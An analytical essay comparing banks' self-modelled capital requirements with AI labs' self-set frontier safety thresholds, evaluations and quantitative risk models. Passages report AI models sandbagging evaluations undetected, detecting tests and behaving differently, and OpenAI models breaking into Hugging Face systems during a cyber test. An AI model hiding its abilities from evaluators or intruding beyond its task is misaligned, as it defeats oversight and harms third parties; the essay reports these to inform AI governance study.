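Backtesting is much weaker for loans, because a loan portfolio produces one default rate a year while a trading desk produces 250 results. Defaults also bunch together in recessions, so it can take a decade or more to tell bias in a model from bad luck. Supervisors therefore have to rely on examining the model before they approve it. The German supervisor had approved the models that Behn and colleagues studied, which suggests that approval did not remove the bias. Examination also takes skilled staff, and the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory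 staff by over 30%, according to Michael Barr, a Fed governor who voted against its latest capital plans (Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*).

### The floor of 2017

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a capital charge based on a year of severe market stress, so that a calm recent period could no longer bring the whole requirement down. In 2017 it also limited how much a bank could reduce its requirement by using its own models. It wrote a standard method for each kind of risk and ruled that a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard methods. If the standard methods give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4.8 billion.

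A supervisor can apply this output floor without understanding the model or proving that anybody cheated. But the floor brings back some of the faults of the 1988 rules. A bank whose models calculate $60 billion in risk-weighted assets because its borrowers are safe has to hold the same capital as one that has understated its risk. It could also replace its loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight, and it wouldn't need more capital until its models reached $72.5 billion.

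How much this matters depends on how well the models track risk. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on average, but a model that underestimates risk can still rank borrowers correctly. Fixed weights hardly distinguish between companies. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* found that banks with models adjusted their lending more closely to estimated default risk, as the 2004 rules intended. This benefit shrinks if the models understate risk more for some loans than for others, because banks will then lend most where the understatement is greatest.

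### The American rules in 2026

The largest American banks must currently calculate their capital requirement twice, once with risk weights that apply to all banks and once with the "advanced approaches", which rely on their own models. They must meet the stricter result, as the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains. The Collins Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, prohibits supervisors from setting large banks' minimum requirements below those that apply to all banks.

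On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to replace the two calculations with one. Banks would no longer use their own models for loans or for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. Aiken, Barger and colleagues argue in a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), that the advanced approaches have added complexity without matching benefits and that standard weights would treat banks more consistently. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, points out in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that the change would make American capital requirements for loans higher than those of foreign competitors, which can still use models.

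For trading, by contrast, banks would keep their models under the proposal. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), expected shortfall would replace value at risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, so unlike value at risk, it would distinguish the bank that loses $120 million on those days from the one that loses $2 billion. Aiken and colleagues defend the models on the same grounds as the banks did in the 1990s. They say that models capture risk more accurately when the data are good, and that the American plan recognises diversification more fully than the Basel standard does.

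But the proposal omits the output floor. Barr objects that it even turns the standard result into a cap, so a bank's own model could lower its requirement but never raise it. If the standard method gives $1 billion for a bank's trading, the bank would need $1 billion in capital even if its model gives $1.2 billion. If its model gives $600 million, it would need only $600 million. The European Union and the United Kingdom do apply the 72.5% floor to trading, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

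Basil (2026), writing for the campaign group Better Markets, calls this a return to the reliance on models that failed before 2008. He also objects that the agencies estimated the effects from data that banks had volunteered in 2023 for a different proposal, and that they have not shown bank by bank that the plan satisfies the Collins Amendment. But *Limited RWA gains support rethink on Fed output floor* calculates that models lowered American banks' risk-weighted assets only slightly at the end of 2025, so a floor would make little difference. That may underestimate the danger, because banks had little to gain from lenient models while they also had to meet the standard requirement, which the proposal would remove.

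Aiken and colleagues estimate that all the proposals together, including changes to the stress tests, would lower the largest banks' requirement for the highest-quality capital by 4.8%. They compare this with an increase of more than $1 trillion in large banks' capital since the crisis. Barr also includes a change to another capital rule and estimates the reduction in a slightly broader kind of capital at 6%, or $60 billion. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

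### Powers given away and taken back

Supervisors kept the power to set thresholds, including the 99% confidence level, the ten-day holding period, the multiplier and the formula for loans. But they let banks measure their own risk, which gave the banks much of the control over the result. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors have taken back some of that power through floors and standard methods, and by doing their own modelling. In its yearly stress test, the Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession, projects each large bank's losses with its own models and uses the result to set an extra capital requirement.

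| Risk | 1988 accord | Rules of 1996 and 2004 | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Fixed weights | The bank's model, if the supervisor approves | Proposed: standard weights that reflect more features of each loan |
| Trading | No separate charge | The bank's model, if the supervisor approves | Proposed: the bank's model, with the standard result as a cap |
| Fraud and failed systems | No separate charge | The bank's model, at the most advanced banks | Proposed: a formula based on business volume |
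| Severe recession | No separate charge | No separate charge | In force: the Federal Reserve's models |

The banks have gained influence over the stress test too. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite comments on the models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks can reasonably ask to see a calculation that determines how much capital they need. But when the board proposed the changes, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that disclosure would let banks game the test. If a bank knows that the models predict a 3% loss on each of two kinds of loan, but believes that one would lose 6%, it can move into the riskier kind and earn more interest without needing more capital.

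People outside the banks and supervisory agencies can contest much less. Begley and colleagues could work from the value-at-risk figures and large daily losses that banks disclose, but Behn and colleagues needed a confidential loan register. Finding out how JPMorgan had halved its value-at-risk figure required a Senate subcommittee with the power to demand documents.

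## AI labs that set and test their own thresholds

When a bank measures its own risk, a supervisor writes the formula and can reject the bank's model. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the thresholds in their own frontier safety frameworks, run most of the tests, judge the results and can rewrite the frameworks. Neither framework lets an outsider stop a release, although the US government used its own powers to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

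### Who holds which power

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Two more thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and systems that could automate or greatly speed up research.

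OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

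These thresholds are mostly descriptions in words, so someone has to decide whether test scores fit them. At OpenAI, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. It can accept the results or ask for slower, more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies.

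| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the chief executive decides |
| Testing | Staff, with outside testers where Anthropic thinks it appropriate | Staff, with outside testers where OpenAI thinks it warranted |
| Deciding what follows | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |
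| Checking the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the risk report after approval | A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Trust if its main argument for going ahead is that other labs' models pose similar risks. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them.

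OpenAI also decides which dangers to test for. A danger gets thresholds only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. In 2025 the company moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. It removed political persuasion from the framework altogether and now handles it through its usage rules.

### What the 2026 revisions altered

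Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

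Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor is handling the risk well and Anthropic has yet to match them. The promise doesn't apply if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that leaves the decision with its executives when commercial pressure is greatest.

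In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, welcomes these reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It prefers an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise the company would not keep, but warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

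Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The threshold for automated research proved especially hard to define. One version depends on the speed of AI progress. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the total gain is ninefold. Progress at double speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Under the July wording, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

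If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI systems doing research brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the speed of progress. The threshold would still not apply, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and progress would be no faster than before. But the company would depend on AI for half of its progress, which is a danger in itself if the AI is unreliable.

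The definition also affects when outside review is required. A full external review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public version of the risk report omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusion. Anthropic is therefore not required to have an outsider check a finding that a model falls below the threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review anyway, and it must approve the reviewers.

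### Claude Opus 4 and an uplift of 2.53

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its system card describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders marked each plan against a list of the steps involved. The internet group scored about 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

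Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was below 2.8 but too close for Anthropic to rely on. Anthropic therefore released the model with its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. It said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires these safeguards, though it had not established that the model had done so.

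Anthropic's policy at the time supported this caution. Since October 2024, it had required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to release the model under weaker safeguards. The Supreme Court had put the burden on the regulator in the benzene case, requiring it to show that the existing limit was dangerous.

The trial could hardly have settled the question. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about 1.5, a modest benefit, to about 4.3, well above 2.8. The uplift is also sensitive to the control group's average score, and would have been 2.9 if that average had been 22% instead of 25%. And since a plan cannot score more than 100%, the highest possible uplift over a control group at 25% is 4, so even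 perfect plans would not have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended the security standard that the model would have to meet. The company no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access who might steal it. Anthropic said that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few employees made little difference. This may well be right, but the company relaxed a requirement just before it first applied, and it didn't need anyone else's consent to do so.

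### Planning a weapon and working in a laboratory

The uplift of 2.53 in planning is weak evidence about the uplift in successful attacks, because it is consistent with both a large uplift and none. Suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed, and the trial scores were the chances of success at each stage. An attacker would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts without the model (0.25⁵) and about once in ten with it (0.63⁵), an uplift of 100. If instead the attacker always fails at some piece of laboratory work that no chatbot can teach, the model provides no uplift.

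In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

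This trial is better evidence than a written plan of whether a novice can do the work, and it suggests that the Opus 4 trial overstated the danger. But it is far from showing that the models were harmless. So few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift, approximately, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

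The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and labs had replaced the models it used by the time the results came out. Waiting for such evidence before each release would make releases much less frequent, but a lab that relies on quicker tests has to guess how those tests relate to real laboratory work.

### When the tests run out

Researchers call a test saturated once a model gets nearly everything right. Such a test is no longer useful for ruling out danger, because the next model cannot score visibly higher. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were saturated by February 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and solving every short coding problem did not show whether a model could do that job.

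According to the system card for Opus 4.6, none of the 16 Anthropic staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, but acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, so that the decision would not depend on the survey alone.

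The staff had used the model every day and probably knew more about it than the remaining tests could show. They also worked for the company that wanted to sell it. None of the 16 who answered said yes, but up to about 17% of similar staff might still have done so. A larger problem may be that the staff disagreed widely about what the model was already doing for them. Their estimates of how much it had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

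Porter described experts who adopt fixed rules because outsiders distrust their judgment. Anthropic has instead moved from fixed rules toward judgment. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 it stopped specifying them in advance because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one first. In 2026 it replaced its lists of required safeguards for future models with a duty to make a convincing argument. These changes were reasonable responses to tests that had stopped working, but outsiders can check a score against a threshold more easily than they can evaluate an argument.

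In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. It gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision did not depend on a score crossing one. On 2 April the company had clarified that it could always take measures that the policy did not require. Here discretion led to more caution, but it also let one company choose which organisations could repair their software first, and those left out had no right of appeal.

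Anthropic has also had to use judgment on the higher biology threshold. In March 2025 it defined the threshold as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026 the test has been whether a model can take the place of a rare specialist. A model that makes every scientist in such a programme twice as fast, but can't supply the specialist's knowledge, would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

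In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the revised threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a step change in advance. More of the same testing would not easily resolve that doubt. Only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, so Anthropic cannot recruit a large comparison sample, and no team can ethically complete the real task to see whether the model was enough.

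### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under the company's framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

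Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first reserving the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

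Astra also saturated the benchmark for this decision, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break out of a protected browser and take control of an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence.

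The evidence that Astra was dangerous was strong, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it. It was less clear whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a target for each safeguard but gives no figure. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on further layers to catch such a person, including filters, monitoring and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

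OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety when a model can hide its abilities.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach beyond the current framework and would revise that framework. It then assessed Astra against the 2025 wording. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify the safety documents it wanted before each training run.

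### The labs' case

Self-assessment is fast. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a release with new safeguards in less than four weeks. If regulators had to approve each new test, labs might have to keep using a saturated test for months. Labs can also test a version of the model that refuses nothing, inspect its internal reasoning and stop a training run at once. Few outsiders have that access, and many of the people who know how to test these models work at the labs.

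A published commitment can also put pressure on the lab that makes it. One of the people who developed the idea of such policies in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant as "forcing functions". If a company has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections, it has a strong reason to build them in time. Outside groups can compare successive versions of a policy and rate the labs against one another. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously.

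Some evidence suggests that the commitments affect behaviour. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 although its uplift was below 2.8. OpenAI labelled its model Critical, accepted weeks of delay, and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. German banks with a similar freedom reported default risks that were too low. The labs' published decisions look better than that. However, researchers could check the banks' estimates against later defaults, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a threshold that is too lenient might go unnoticed for years.

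Labs have also relaxed their commitments when they became inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The delay was trivial and the explanation plausible, but Anthropic itself decided how to change the deadline it had missed.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties, rather than the labs themselves, to decide which labs must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

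### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that better tests will not be enough, because the people who measure AI models work in the same industry as those who build them, under the same competitive pressure. The three expect Goodhart's law to apply, and compare the situation with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's pollution only during the test.

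They argue that with AI, no engineer needs to plan the deception. Training rewards a model for doing well, so the model may learn to behave differently when it detects a test. They cite direct evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic also accepts the danger and declines to guarantee that it can always make the case against sabotage, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

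A lab wants its model to score high on coding tests, and training on leaked questions will raise that score. On a test of weapons knowledge, a high score brings delays and costs, and leaked questions would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Any error in Astra's 100% was probably in that direction. The risk with danger tests is that a lab may not try hard enough to bring out what a model can do, or that the model may hide it. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts, though it thought the effect was small.

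Gasser and colleagues also object that labs and governments put far more effort into testing models before release than into monitoring them afterwards. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that even the terminology for monitoring deployed models was unsettled. A model that answers one question at a time in a test may behave differently when a customer connects it to company email and lets it work for days.

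The setting also mattered before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test meant to measure their cyber risk broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A month later, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the team that assessed such risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

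Gasser and colleagues propose that every important evaluation framework should expire unless somebody shows that it still works. Independent reviewers with different incentives would check whether the scores still match what happens in use. They also want evaluators to report several measures side by side instead of a single total.

An expiry date would deal with saturated tests, but someone would still have to decide who writes the replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI already replace their tests often, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare successive models. Independent reviewers could run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both results. They would need access to models the labs no longer sell and to versions that do not refuse requests, which only the labs can provide.

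## Models that turn benchmark scores into expected harm

The thresholds in labs' frameworks mostly describe what a model can do. SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, wants labs and governments to estimate the harm it could cause as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to convert a model's benchmark scores into a probability of harm, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in extra cybercrime a year.

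Safeguards lower the risk without changing the capability score, so a lab that has only the score can't tell whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also overlook how abilities combine. If an attack has two hard steps that each succeed one time in ten, a model that triples the chance of success at each step raises the chance of a complete attack from 1% to 9%. A lab that tests the two abilities separately might consider both increases tolerable.

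Officials can also compare an estimate in dollars or deaths with other dangers and set a limit in the same unit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical estimate can turn out to be wrong. If a lab predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, it has to revisit its estimate, whereas almost no outcome would contradict a prediction of "significant" harm.

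### From benchmark tasks to a distribution of harm

The method has six steps. The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybercrime this gives about 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, common in the past and likely to change with AI. They then split each scenario into four quantities:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

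The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any of its necessary steps fails.

In the third step, the modelers estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and a specialist's judgment. To test whether the specialist would catch mistakes, they falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to him, and he disputed all three.

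The fourth step is to choose benchmarks relevant to the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two benchmarks to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

No data link such puzzles to crime, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. The modellers ask, for example, how likely a gang would be to develop a certain piece of malware with an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. *Mapping AI Benchmark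 Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of the same technique as a precedent.

In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

Collecting expert estimates for these models takes a lot of work. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to make 50 estimates, twice, for a single scenario. One expert's value with AI was a third of their value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. Most of the estimates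 of how much AI helps attackers therefore came from an AI lab's own product.

### One ransomware scenario

In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a known software flaw, steal the firm's data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year. The attack has nine technical steps, with chances of success from 50% (running malicious code on the victim's machines) to 90% (collecting the data). All nine succeed 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly to restore its systems, so the yearly harm is

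10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

Each estimate has a 90% range. The last column of the table gives the yearly harm at each end of that range, with the other estimates kept at their best guesses.

| Estimate | Best guess | Range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
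| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% | $41 million to $184 million |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $60 million to $213 million |

The number of groups matters most, and the modellers reach it through a series of guesses. They start with 700 gangs that rent ransomware from larger organisations, and assume that about a third are the right size and that 40% of those attack firms of this kind. They then assume that 40% of those gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. In their sources, the share of ransomware attacks that involve data theft ranges from 30% to 96%. Assuming that 80% of the gangs use both methods, rather than 40%, would roughly double the estimated harm.

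The range widens when attackers use AI. For attackers with full use of AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers give a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. If the AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion. A regulator with a limit of $500 million for this scenario could not say with confidence whether the harm from either kind of AI would exceed it. The human experts expected AI to add far more harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much, so whether a model passes could depend on which group is asked.

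Some of the links between benchmarks and crimes are also weak. The modellers use Cybench to estimate AI's effect on ransom negotiations, largely because it contains cryptography puzzles, and acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks is ideal for this.

In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, giving attackers the AI of 2025 lowered the estimated harm. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the drop seems to come from how the modellers calculate averages. They combine the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value, counting the best guess four times. With values of 1, 10 and 40 groups, the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. An expert who keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the average to 10, even without believing that AI deters any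 groups. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

### False precision

People normally trust a probability when the forecaster has a track record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, and who can therefore be 95% confident in the next one. Nobody has a comparable record for harm from AI. Estimates for cybercrime can at least draw on the attacks that police and security firms count, which are only some of the total, but there is no past rate on which to base an estimate for an AI system escaping human control.

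Small doubts also add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with only seven parts, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole drops to about 70%. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims about the future, but they found that trying to put numbers on an argument can improve it.

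Defenders of quantification can reply that a lab without numbers makes the same guesses but doesn't write them down. A lab that releases a model because its uplift is not "meaningful" has also assumed something about how many people will attack and how often they will succeed. Anyone who thinks 40% is the wrong share of gangs in the ransomware scenario can replace it and recalculate, which they can't do with an unstated assumption. The modellers also want to build a track record by publishing predictions before trials of AI's effect on hackers. Checking the predictions against real crime will be harder, because AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time.

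The reply shows that labs cannot avoid guessing, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that people who see only the total will trust it too much. A single hidden error could also push every estimate in the same direction. If there is a 20% chance that testers failed to bring out an ability that makes the true harm ten times larger, an estimate of $100 million should be $280 million (0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $1,000 million). Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other quantity in their models, which currently omit it.

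Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact figures. As with fault trees, comparing safeguards is safer than relying on the total, because an error in the number of ransomware groups changes the estimated harm but not which safeguard prevents more of it. A lab could reasonably use such a model to choose between safeguards long before anyone should use it to decide whether a release is safe.

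### Labs without a stated tolerance

Even a perfect estimate of harm can't determine whether a model should be released unless someone has said how much harm is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from SaferAI, graded twelve labs' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether they state a risk tolerance. None states one as a combination of probability and severity. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI gives figures for severity, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but no probability, so it could accept a one-in-ten chance of such an attack or reject a one-in-a-million chance and still be consistent with its framework.

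No lab documents how it arrived at its risk tolerance. Almost all labs scored 0% on asking outsiders for guidance. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned research and information from industry forums.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A lab that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on the part that includes risk tolerance, so the labs have little to learn from one another there.

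The percentages need some caution. SaferAI advocates quantified tolerances, so its grades partly measure how far labs are from its own ideal. It also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The graders assessed what labs promise in their documents rather than what they do, and they graded Anthropic on a policy it replaced in February 2026. AI Lab Watch, which rates conduct more broadly, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI gives them 21% and 20%. But the finding that no lab states an acceptable probability of disaster doesn't depend on how the graders weighted their criteria, and anyone can check it by reading the documents.

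### Who should set the tolerance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management standards call for setting criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. The order matters because a lab that already knows its model's estimated risk can choose a tolerance just above it.

Labs know their models best and can revise a limit within days. But they earn revenue from a release, while much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with them, such as the owners of a small firm that loses its data. Each lab also sees only its own share of the harm, so nobody decides how much is acceptable in total. If six labs each consider $100 million a year of additional cybercrime acceptable, and the harms add up, the victims lose $600 million a year.

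A legislature can set a limit for all labs together and weigh it against the benefits of AI, and voters can remove its members. But it is slow and would have to delegate much of the work. Murray and colleagues propose translating a general tolerance into a limit for each scenario, based on the scenario's share of the total risk. If a parliament accepts $1 billion a year of AI-enabled cybercrime and the modellers decide that the ransomware scenario represents a tenth of it, the limit for that scenario is $100 million. If they decide on a fiftieth, it is $20 million. The modellers have not found a credible way to calculate total risk, so this share would be another expert judgment, and whoever made it would hold much of the parliament's power to set the limit.

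One argument for having a regulator translate benchmark scores into expected harm is that it could publish its reasoning and revise that reasoning as the evidence changes. But the regulator would still depend on labs for test results and on a small pool of experts, many of whom work for labs. It would also have less right than a legislature to decide how many deaths a society should risk for faster research.

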